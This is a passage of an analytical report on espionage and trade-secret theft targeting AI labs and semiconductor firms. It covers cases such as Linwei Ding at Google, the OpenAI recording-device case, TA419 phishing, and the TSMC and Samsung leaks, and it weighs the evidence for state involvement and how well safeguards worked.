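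Talent programmes recruit scientists more openly. Chinese national and local governments offer researchers abroad salaries, laboratory funds or other benefits if they move to China or work there part of the time. Many countries compete for scientists, and joining such a programme is not in itself theft. Problems arise when participants hide the arrangement from their employer or take the employer's information with them.

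In the best-known case of concealment, a US jury in 2021 convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal investigators about his ties to China's Thousand Talents Plan, and of tax offences over money from a Chinese university. Prosecutors did not charge him with theft. In Linwei Ding's case, the judge did not accept a later talent-plan application as proof of intent to help China. Membership of a programme can show a motive or a conflict of interest, but proving theft takes evidence of what the person took.

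### Pressure and intimidation

A government can threaten people inside its borders to influence someone abroad. A researcher in San Francisco whose parents live in an authoritarian country may be vulnerable to this, whatever the researcher's own loyalties. Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its employees after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

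Pressure on the families of AI researchers is plausible, but it has less public evidence behind it than any other approach described here. A company's warning that it could happen is weak evidence that it has, and the closest documented example is outside AI. A man who had moved from China to Oregon photographed a US naval base and recruited a Navy employee as a source. After their arrest, he and the operative who had recruited him both said they had not been free to refuse China's Ministry of State Security, according to The Korea Daily. Both men had an obvious reason to present themselves as victims, and the account does not mention threats to relatives.

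The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because someone whose relative has been threatened has good reason to keep quiet. Employees with family abroad would have another reason to keep quiet if their lab treated them as suspects.

Intimidation can also happen face to face. In November 2026 Constantin reported that a Russian had been charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software for governments and businesses. She groups the case with state espionage, but stalking is a crime whatever the motive, so the charge alone does not show that the accused was working for the Russian state or wanted Palantir's technology.

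### Impersonation by email

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility*, published on 1 October 2026, was the first public report on a hacking group that the cybersecurity company calls TA419. The group's activity is the best-documented case of strangers approaching people in the AI world under false names. In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military's use of Claude. Markovic (2026) reports in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* that from 8 July they wrote as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

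The first message invited the target to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls. Only people who replied received a link, which led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. The page relayed everything the victim typed to Microsoft in real time, so the login worked as usual while the hackers captured the logged-in session. Common forms of two-factor authentication, such as one-time codes, therefore gave no protection.

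Proofpoint recommends passkeys, logins that work only at the genuine website's address, according to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026). It also advises people to check unexpected invitations through a separate channel. Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre on technology and democracy, did this with an invitation from the false Parker. He found the email "slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field and realised that the sender was an impostor (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, Reuters story on AsiaOne, 2026).

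Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware and internet infrastructure the group used and on its targets, which matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. Different groups can share malware and rent similar infrastructure, and other governments are also interested in American AI policy. Together, the three kinds of evidence still make a Chinese group likely, but they do not show who gave the orders. Proofpoint calls the group "China-aligned" and did not directly link it to the Chinese government (Otto, 2026, *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*). The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

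The recent campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, but TA419 had gone after think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Proofpoint did not identify any victims or say whether the hackers had got into any account. It thought the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

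TA419's activity is good evidence of an effort to learn what American policy experts think, but only indirect evidence of a threat to labs' technical secrets. Still, the method would need little change to work on a researcher. Researchers are routinely invited to review papers or join conference committees, and even an honest reply to the first email might contain something useful to the sender.

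### Job applications under false identities

An outsider can also try to become an employee. In the filing for its share listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted by Constantin). Companies list many remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so most of these warnings are weak evidence. This one is stronger because Anthropic was also reporting something that had already happened, and a company can face legal action for misleading its investors. The statement does not show how many applicants there were, whether any were hired or whether a government had sent them.

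North Korea runs the best-known scheme of this kind. Its IT workers, many of them living in China or Russia, apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. A helper in the United States receives the laptop the employer sends and keeps it running at an American address. The worker controls it from abroad, so the connection looks local to the employer. Most of the salary goes to the North Korean government.

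The scheme has reached at least one company that works with AI. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over an operation that it said had placed workers at more than 100 American companies. According to the department, the workers gained access to sensitive data and source code, including restricted military data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The contractor is not a frontier lab, and the case does not show that any frontier lab has hired North Korean workers.

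A North Korean worker who mainly wants a salary has reason to do the job well and avoid attention, while a spy with a specific assignment may look for certain files and leave. Employers may not be able to tell the two apart when they apply, but both kinds of deception would be harder if employers checked that the person on the documents is the one who attends the interview and turns up for work.

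### What the official figures count

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency publishes the figures that seem to come closest to measuring these approaches. It collects reports of suspicious contacts from contractors and universities cleared to handle classified information, and identifies which were attempts by foreign entities to obtain sensitive information or technology. It identified about 2,900 such attempts for the 2025 fiscal year, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report, according to IANS. The number of reports fell over the same period from about 32,000 to more than 22,000.

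Incidents therefore rose by about 7 percent while reports fell by roughly 30 percent. About one report in twelve led to an identified incident in the earlier period (2,700 / 32,000), and about one in eight in the later one (2,900 / 22,000). Contractors may have stopped reporting harmless contacts, or the agency may have become better at recognising hostile ones. The totals are consistent with either explanation. The small rise in identified incidents could also reflect either more spying or better detection of the same amount.

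The figures are even less useful for judging the threat to AI firms. They cover all cleared industry, from shipbuilding to aerospace, and AI work is only part of it. The duty to report suspicious contacts applies to cleared contractors and doesn't extend to a lab's ordinary commercial research. The count also includes failed attempts, and a clumsy email counts as much as a year-long effort to recruit a senior engineer.

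Other totals have similar problems. Ynetnews reports that a House committee counted more than 60 major Chinese espionage cases in the United States over four years, but that count covers targets of every kind. The Korea Daily cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that China employs about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel, but that figure includes the Ministry of Public Security, which mainly does domestic policing.

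The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments started together in 2023, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people who spoke to the New York Times, though a White House official pointed to other enforcement and counterintelligence work. If prosecutions now fall, it could simply be because fewer investigators are looking for technology theft.

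## What insiders have taken from AI companies

The best-documented accusations against insiders at leading AI companies concern Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. Ding is appealing his theft convictions. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and has not stood trial. Both men were already employees, so their cases mainly test the controls that apply after hiring.

### How Ding copied Google's files

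Google hired Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centres, Courthouse News reports. According to the 2024 indictment, his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that ran on it and the AI models it supported. He took more than 2,000 pages. They covered Google's own AI chips as well as the graphics processors he worked on, so he probably did not need all of them for his job. Google could have limited the loss through compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information their work requires.

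Ding uploaded files to a personal account from May 2022 until the following spring. Before uploading, he pasted the contents of Google's documents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as new files. A Google security manager testified that the pasting removed identifying information and so evaded the company's internal security systems, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A filter that looks for identifying information can miss such copies. Blocking uploads to personal accounts, or flagging any employee who uploads hundreds of files, would not have depended on that information.

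According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding was meanwhile secretly forming ties with Chinese AI companies. In June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, the head of a Beijing startup offered him the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding later spent about five months in China, where he helped the startup look for investors, and then founded his own company in Shanghai. He told the company's chat group that he knew Google's computing platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

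Google did not know about Ding's involvement with either company. Rules on outside employment usually rely on staff to declare it, which someone stealing files is unlikely to do. Checks of foreign company registers or startup events might have revealed his second job. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office while he was in China, so Google's door records falsely showed him there. Google could have caught this by comparing the badge records with where he was logging in from.

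### Nineteen months before the full discovery

Google first noticed a problem that December, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google left his network access in place.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop and searched his full network history only after learning this, and found the uploads that had started 19 months earlier. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. FBI agents searched his home the day before the flight and arrested him in March.

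The evidence had been in Google's logs for more than a year before anyone looked. A full search after the first alarm would have found it three weeks sooner. The delay may have mattered, because the U.S. Department of Justice says Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

### Why the theft charges stood and the espionage charges fell

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft and added the espionage charges later. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. He also said that Ding had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. That second argument was weak against the theft charges, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is a crime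 even if the copier does nothing further with it. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on every count, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.

The same argument was more effective against the espionage charges. Before the trial, Ding had asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss them because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the law requires no such sponsorship, Courthouse News reports. He later overturned the espionage convictions because he found the evidence of intent too weak even under that reading of the law.

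Judge Chhabria acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage because no trial evidence linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government there, and nothing indicated that Ding meant to hand secrets to an official, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

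In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026), two lawyers point out that a defendant's timing, and even his ineptitude, can undermine the proof. A competent intelligence service may also escape the espionage law, because it would try to leave no record of whom the theft was for.

The court set sentencing on the remaining theft counts for 1 September, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

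### The recorder at OpenAI

The allegations against Alfozan involve a hidden microphone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's account, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. It was plugged into a USB port and wrapped in toilet paper. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days.

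Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say cameras filmed him on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. The FBI also says he used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant the device, and that the couple and a relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, 2026). Agents arrested him on 9 October.

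If the account is correct, several ordinary controls were too loose. Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. A company can restrict that information for executive rooms, and a badge reader on the door could have kept him out. OpenAI now keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to Constantin. Staff found the device quickly, but it may not have been the first. Prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, and that what he meant to do with them "remains under investigation", IANS reports.

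In November prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). They have not charged him over those files. The only charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which doesn't require proof that anyone discussed a trade secret or that a foreign state was involved.

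Most of the public evidence about Saudi Arabia comes from arguments over bail. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Such contacts may give a defendant a place to flee to and the money to get there, but they do not show that he recorded a meeting for a government.

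Tse reversed his decision on 24 November and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The day after the ruling, they asked the court to revoke his release, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer says Alfozan has complied with every condition and is not a flight risk, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging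 OpenAI HQ* (2026).

### Similar conduct with and without a state

An older case at Twitter, unlike those against Ding and Alfozan so far, produced proof of a state link that both persuaded a jury and survived the trial judge's review. Two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of the government, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Prosecutors showed that a Saudi official had given Abouammo an expensive watch and several hundred thousand dollars. His lawyers argued that he had been paid for legitimate work, but in 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and has never stood trial.

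The two men passed on personal data, so their case does not show how often states obtain AI methods. It does show that evidence of payments, meetings and a named official who received the information can prove a link to a state. It has no bearing on Alfozan's guilt, since the country involved is the main thing the two cases have in common.

Engineers also take files to American competitors. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving to found a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received an 18-month sentence in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him a few months later. Like Ding, he copied thousands of pages or files and started his own firm, but prosecutors did not accuse him of spying because his firm was in California.

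Chhabria raised this comparison himself in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360. Levandowski's prosecution is some evidence against that suspicion, though it followed a referral by the judge in a lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, Google's sister company. Many such disputes stay in the civil courts. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI, which said it had no interest in other labs' secrets.

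### Why court cases give no rate

The number of prosecutions is almost useless for estimating the number of thefts, because a theft reaches court only if the company notices and reports it and prosecutors can prove it. Nobody knows how often each step happens. If the chance were one in two at each of the three steps, one theft in eight would be prosecuted, and two prosecutions would imply about 16 thefts. If it were one in five, one theft in 125 would be prosecuted, and two prosecutions would imply about 250.

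The cases that reach court are also unusual. Copying files leaves records that investigators can find years later, but describing a training method over dinner does not. Careless thieves are also easier to catch. Google discovered Ding's first uploads only because he made more and then advertised his company at a public event. If he had stopped in the spring of 2023 and resigned quietly, Google might never have searched his history.

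From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to find theft that benefited China, so the large share of cases involving China in those years partly reflects where investigators were looking. Rules of evidence also limit what comes out at trial. Chhabria barred some material from the FBI's interview with Ding, so the jury did not see everything that investigators had collected.

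The cases are much better evidence of how theft happens than of the harm it does. They show that one engineer at a company with Google's resources could copy documents for about a year without being stopped. Ding was promising investors a computing platform like Google's, but the trial did not establish that anyone in China had built one from the files.

### Prosecution as a deterrent

After the Ding verdict, the US attorney in San Francisco said the jury had "delivered a clear message" that theft of valuable technology would not go unpunished, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The espionage convictions were overturned in August, which weakened that message.

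Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. For theft from AI companies, that likelihood depends first on the companies' monitoring, because the FBI cannot investigate an upload that nobody has noticed. Prosecution is probably best at deterring employees who have careers and families in the United States and are tempted by money. It does less to deter someone who can leave the country in time, as Alzabarah did, and very little to deter the foreign officer directing the operation.

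Sentences vary widely. An Israeli citizen who pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip designs in Arizona was sentenced only to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Prosecutors have also struggled to convict companies with state ties. The Chinese state-owned chip maker Fujian Jinhua was acquitted in 2024, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024), and the government dropped its case against Pangang two years later.

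The Disruptive Technology Strike Force put prosecutors, FBI agents and export-control investigators on the same cases to make prosecution more likely. It had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, roughly one a month. They include Ding's prosecution, but some were for smuggling or breaching export controls rather than theft.

The Trump administration's reported decision to disband the strike force may have made new cases less likely, although the White House points to its other enforcement work. Recent prosecutions do not settle the matter, because Ding's 2026 trial came from an investigation that began while the strike force existed, and the case against Alfozan began with a device that OpenAI itself found. The number of new investigations since the strike force closed would be better evidence, but the government has not published it.

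On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminal groups and others. Misuse differs from theft, because someone can misuse a model through an ordinary customer account, and stealing a training method need not harm anyone directly. The task force could take over some of the strike force's work, but its stated purpose does not guarantee this, and after one month it has no record to judge.

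The US government can also punish companies that stand to gain from stolen secrets. In February 2026 the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time, sanctioning a Russian broker and two companies over secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions can reach people whom American police cannot arrest. They will probably hurt companies that need American banks, suppliers or customers much more than those that sell only at home.

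## How chip-making knowledge has been taken and guarded

A stolen chip recipe is hard to use partly because small losses at each step compound. One Samsung memory process has about 620 steps. If each step independently ruined one chip in a thousand, about 54 percent of the chips would survive (0.999^620 ≈ 0.54). At one in a hundred, only 0.2 percent would. Defects in a real factory are less regular than this, but small errors in a copied recipe may still leave a company with very few working chips to sell.

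Engineers raise the share of working chips by finding which step causes a fault, often because they have seen a similar one before. Written secrets are narrower than this experience. In one case, TSMC sought confidentiality for the material and thickness of a protective layer, the contents of cleaning solutions and quality measures for its plants, according to an order of Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court. A newcomer who copied the thickness exactly might still not know what to change when the layer failed.

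A chip maker that wants to catch up has good reason to hire its rivals' engineers, even if they bring no files with them. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher, left TSMC in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The ban applied only to Samsung and had expired by 2017, when he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker.

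### TSMC's secrets at a Japanese supplier

TSMC calls its newest process in volume production "2-nanometre", a label for a generation of technology rather than the size of any part. Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC on yield, the share of chips that work, before joining the marketing department of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC. From 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information. Prosecutors said he wanted to help his new employer improve its etching machines, which cut patterns into the wafer, and win more orders from TSMC (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026).

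The thefts needed little technical skill. Domino Theory, citing the court's summary, reports that in August 2023 an engineer, Wu Ping-chun, opened a file on his work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters and let Chen Li-ming photograph the screen. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a file from home over a remote connection, and Chen photographed that too.

A third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access rights to the database he wanted. For about a year he logged in with an unwitting colleague's account and password, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's report on the final ruling (2026). He sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre. Focus Taiwan (2026) had earlier described the same charges as concerning 14-nanometre technology, which is far older, probably because Taiwan's list of protected technologies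 covers all processes at 14 nanometres and below.

In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Ko received the shortest term because he helped establish the facts. In July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of the two Chens, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

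The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), which the subsidiary can avoid by paying NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Tokyo Electron said after the first indictments that it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties. Investigators did find TSMC's secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage, but the secrets may have gone no further.

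Nobody has shown that a government was behind these thefts. The court found that Chen Li-ming acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. Taiwanese prosecutors are also investigating Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC executive whom the company accuses of taking secrets to the American chip maker Intel. Intel has said it has no reason to believe the allegation.

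### A deputy manager and an alleged Chinese recruiter

A separate TSMC case does involve an alleged state operative. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, for allegedly copying 21 documents to use in China. They say a Hong Kong man named Ding Xiaohu recruited him through an intermediary, and that the two planned a company in China to analyse semiconductor materials. The deputy manager allegedly drafted a plan, the "Blue Ocean Project", to recruit Taiwanese engineers for the company, and copied the documents to impress Chinese investors and advisers (Hsieh and Kao, 2026, *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China*).

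The prosecutors say Ding Xiaohu took instructions from a branch of the Chinese military's Political Work Department. He had travelled to Taiwan since 2018, sometimes under cover of religious exchanges, and allegedly recruited serving and retired Taiwanese officers (TechSoda gives the fullest account in *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China*). He died in detention before his own spying trial ended, so no court will decide whom he worked for, and the indictment contains only the prosecutors' side. If the prosecutors are right, the main aim was to recruit people, and the documents mostly served to prove the deputy manager was worth backing.

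TSMC noticed unusual activity during an internal audit and recovered all 21 documents before anyone transferred them. But the alleged connection to China emerged from evidence the authorities had seized while investigating Ding Xiaohu. A company can discover through an audit that an employee has taken files home, but it may need a counterintelligence service to find out who asked for them.

### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

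The Samsung case is the best evidence of what a rival can do with both a manufacturing process and the people who know it. Samsung spent about 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) and five years developing a process for making DRAM, the main working memory in computers. South Korean prosecutors say the process reached ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016. Reuters reported that in December 2025 they indicted ten people and said the leak had helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips need.

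A Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT allegedly copied about 600 steps of a process recipe plan by hand (Diep, 2025, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). The plan lists the equipment, materials and production method for each step.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* describes a plan called Project Hefei, which prosecutors attribute to CXMT's head of development, a former Samsung development chief. The article draws on leaked court documents first described by the Korean outlet NoCut News. According to the prosecutors, CXMT planned to get the recipe by September 2016 and hire key Samsung engineers by October. It would then finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018. Even this optimistic schedule allowed nearly two years to reach production after CXMT had the recipe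 and the engineers.

Some of the people convicted have themselves said that CXMT used Samsung's technology. A former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon, who had spent almost three decades at the company, testified that CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology (TechSpot, 2026, *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*). In September 2026 a former Samsung manager who was appealing a long sentence admitted for the first time that CXMT's process had been Samsung's (Chae, 2026, *"100% Samsung's"*). He may have hoped that showing remorse would shorten his sentence, but he also had reason not to confirm the central accusation against him.

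CXMT, however, has said publicly that its technology grew out of its own research and documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can combine licensed designs with someone else's manufacturing settings. The convictions so far are of individuals. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former senior manager to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won, and it also sentenced an employee of a partner company to prison (DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*). In April 2026 Jeon was also sentenced to seven years (Emirates 24/7's *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, which doesn't name him).

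Estimates of the damage are rough. Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that prosecutors put Samsung's lost revenue at about 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in 2024 alone. Attributing all of this to the leak assumes that CXMT would otherwise have sold almost nothing that year. Without the leak, CXMT might still have developed a process, but more slowly, and some of its customers might have bought from Samsung's other competitors.

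Samsung's South Korean rival SK Hynix had a smaller leak. A former employee of its China office passed secrets about image sensors to Chinese companies while looking for a job at companies including HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld his 18-month sentence (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). He had downloaded documents from an internal server and printed or photographed them, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026).

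### ASML's files and former engineers

ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines, has lost information to Russia as well. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison. He had worked for ASML and the Dutch chip maker NXP, and he admitted copying files and sending them to someone in Russia. The court convicted him of breaking European sanctions, which forbid giving Russia certain technical help, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the Russian government had recruited him. Russia's chip industry is far behind ASML's main customers, so basic information about setting up a production line may be more useful there than the newest secrets.

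In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to people familiar with the project, the team had finished the machine early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Some recruits received large signing bonuses and worked under false names.

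The former ASML engineers probably saved the team years of searching for a workable design, but the sources described difficulties with precision optics, which ASML itself buys from Zeiss. Younger staff took apart and reassembled components from older machines on camera to record how the parts worked. Hiring retired engineers and dismantling purchased equipment can both be lawful. The false names suggest that the project wanted to hide whom it had hired, but they do not establish that anyone brought stolen files.

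ASML has resisted calling one of its losses espionage. In 2019 a California court awarded it $845 million against XTAL, a company founded by former ASML employees, over stolen software for improving chip patterns. A Dutch newspaper linked the theft to the Chinese government, but ASML rejected the idea of a national conspiracy and blamed a small group of its former staff. ASML has customers in China, which gives it a commercial reason to play down any role the government had, but it had also seen the evidence in the lawsuit.

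### Phishing against Taiwan's chip industry

Hackers have also tried to break into chip firms from outside. In July 2025 Proofpoint reported that three groups it considers China-aligned had sent phishing emails to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. One group posed as graduate students looking for work and wrote to recruiters and personnel staff from hijacked university email accounts. Opening the supposed job application could install malware that gave the hackers control of the computer. Another group posed as an investment firm that wanted to collaborate and wrote to financial analysts who follow the industry.

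Personnel staff are convenient targets because they have to open documents from strangers. Their computers are unlikely to hold process recipes, but an attacker could use them to reach other systems or find out which engineers are unhappy. Proofpoint published good evidence of the attempts and the methods, but no proof that the hackers had taken chip designs or recipes. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes all cyberattacks.

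### The evidence for a state's involvement

| Case | Who received the information, or was meant to | Evidence of a state's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2-nanometre process | A Japanese supplier's Taiwanese subsidiary | None; the court found a personal career motive |
| TSMC's 21 documents | A planned company in China | Prosecutors allege that the recruiter took military orders |
| Samsung's memory process | CXMT | Local government money in the company; no court finding that the state directed the theft |
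| SK Hynix's image sensors | Chinese companies | None; the employee was looking for a job |
| ASML and NXP files | A contact in Russia | A sanctions conviction, which did not require a state recruiter |
| Extreme ultraviolet prototype | A project with Chinese government targets | Strong if Reuters' sources are right, but theft is unproven |
| Phishing in Taiwan | Hackers whom Proofpoint calls China-aligned | Technical attribution; no known loss of chip secrets |

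The proof of theft is strongest for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, where the thieves were helping a company in a friendly country. The clearest account of state direction concerns the Shenzhen prototype, which may have relied more on lawful hiring than on stolen files. CXMT is the hardest case to classify. Hefei's city government helped fund it, and China wants its own memory industry, but CXMT also had an ordinary commercial motive to catch up with Samsung, whose loss would have been much the same whether the motive was national or commercial.

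### Core-technology laws in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan can punish the theft of important technology for use abroad without proving that a foreign state was involved, though the penalties are lower. In 2022 the legislature added crimes involving "national core key technologies" to the National Security Act, according to the law firm Atsumi & Sakai's *Taiwan's National Security Act and National Core Key Technologies* (2025). Stealing such a technology for a foreign country, mainland China or an organisation that either controls carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. Stealing it for use outside Taiwan, even with no government involved, carries 3 to 10 years and a fine of up to NT$50 million.

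Prosecutors used the second offence against Chen Wei-chieh, according to a detention ruling by the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (2026). He admitted copying the files and sending them to Chen Li-ming but denied breaking the National Security Act. Prosecutors did not need to tie him to the Japanese government, but American prosecutors could not keep their espionage convictions against Linwei Ding without enough evidence that he meant to help a foreign government. Taiwan's approach makes severe punishment easier to obtain, but it treats an employee who helps a Japanese supplier as a threat to national security.

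The TSMC verdicts in April 2026 were the first convictions under the 2022 provisions (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*). They also made a company, Tokyo Electron, liable for the first time. Prosecutors had charged it with failing to prevent its staff from stealing secrets (Taipei Times' *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electron in TSMC secrets theft case*, 2025). The fine is small for a company of its size, but the prospect of a criminal record gives suppliers a reason to check what recruits from their customers bring with them. Suppliers can search their own storage, which TSMC cannot do.

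Taiwan also requires people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get permission before visiting mainland China. TSMC pays for most of its own research, which limits how many engineers the rule covers.

According to TechSpot, South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act restricts the disclosure abroad of "national core technologies", which include advanced memory processes. Anyone who leaks one abroad faces at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million). The amendment that raised the fine, which took effect in July 2025, also changed what prosecutors must prove. They now need to show only that the leaker knew the technology would go abroad, whereas before they had to show that this was the leaker's purpose. A separate law on strategic industries lets companies and designated specialists agree to limit the specialists'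 later work for foreign competitors.

The harsher rules came too late for the Samsung leak, because courts cannot normally apply a heavier penalty to earlier conduct. Yoo (2026), in *"Tens of trillions of won in damage" from memory technology leak*, contrasts a prison term of six years and four months with the estimated losses and reports that 90 percent of South Koreans want tougher punishment. Longer terms may deter engineers who expect to return home, but they matter less to those who plan a new career in China, unless prosecutors can arrest them on a visit home.

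### How the safeguards performed

Chip makers divide a process among specialist teams and give outside suppliers only the information they need for their own machines or chemicals. These limits seem to have slowed Chen Li-ming, who needed three TSMC employees and nearly two years to collect what he wanted. Each additional accomplice could also have reported him. But somebody has to make the steps work together, so Samsung had a document containing the whole sequence, and dividing the work gives little protection if one engineer can open such a document.

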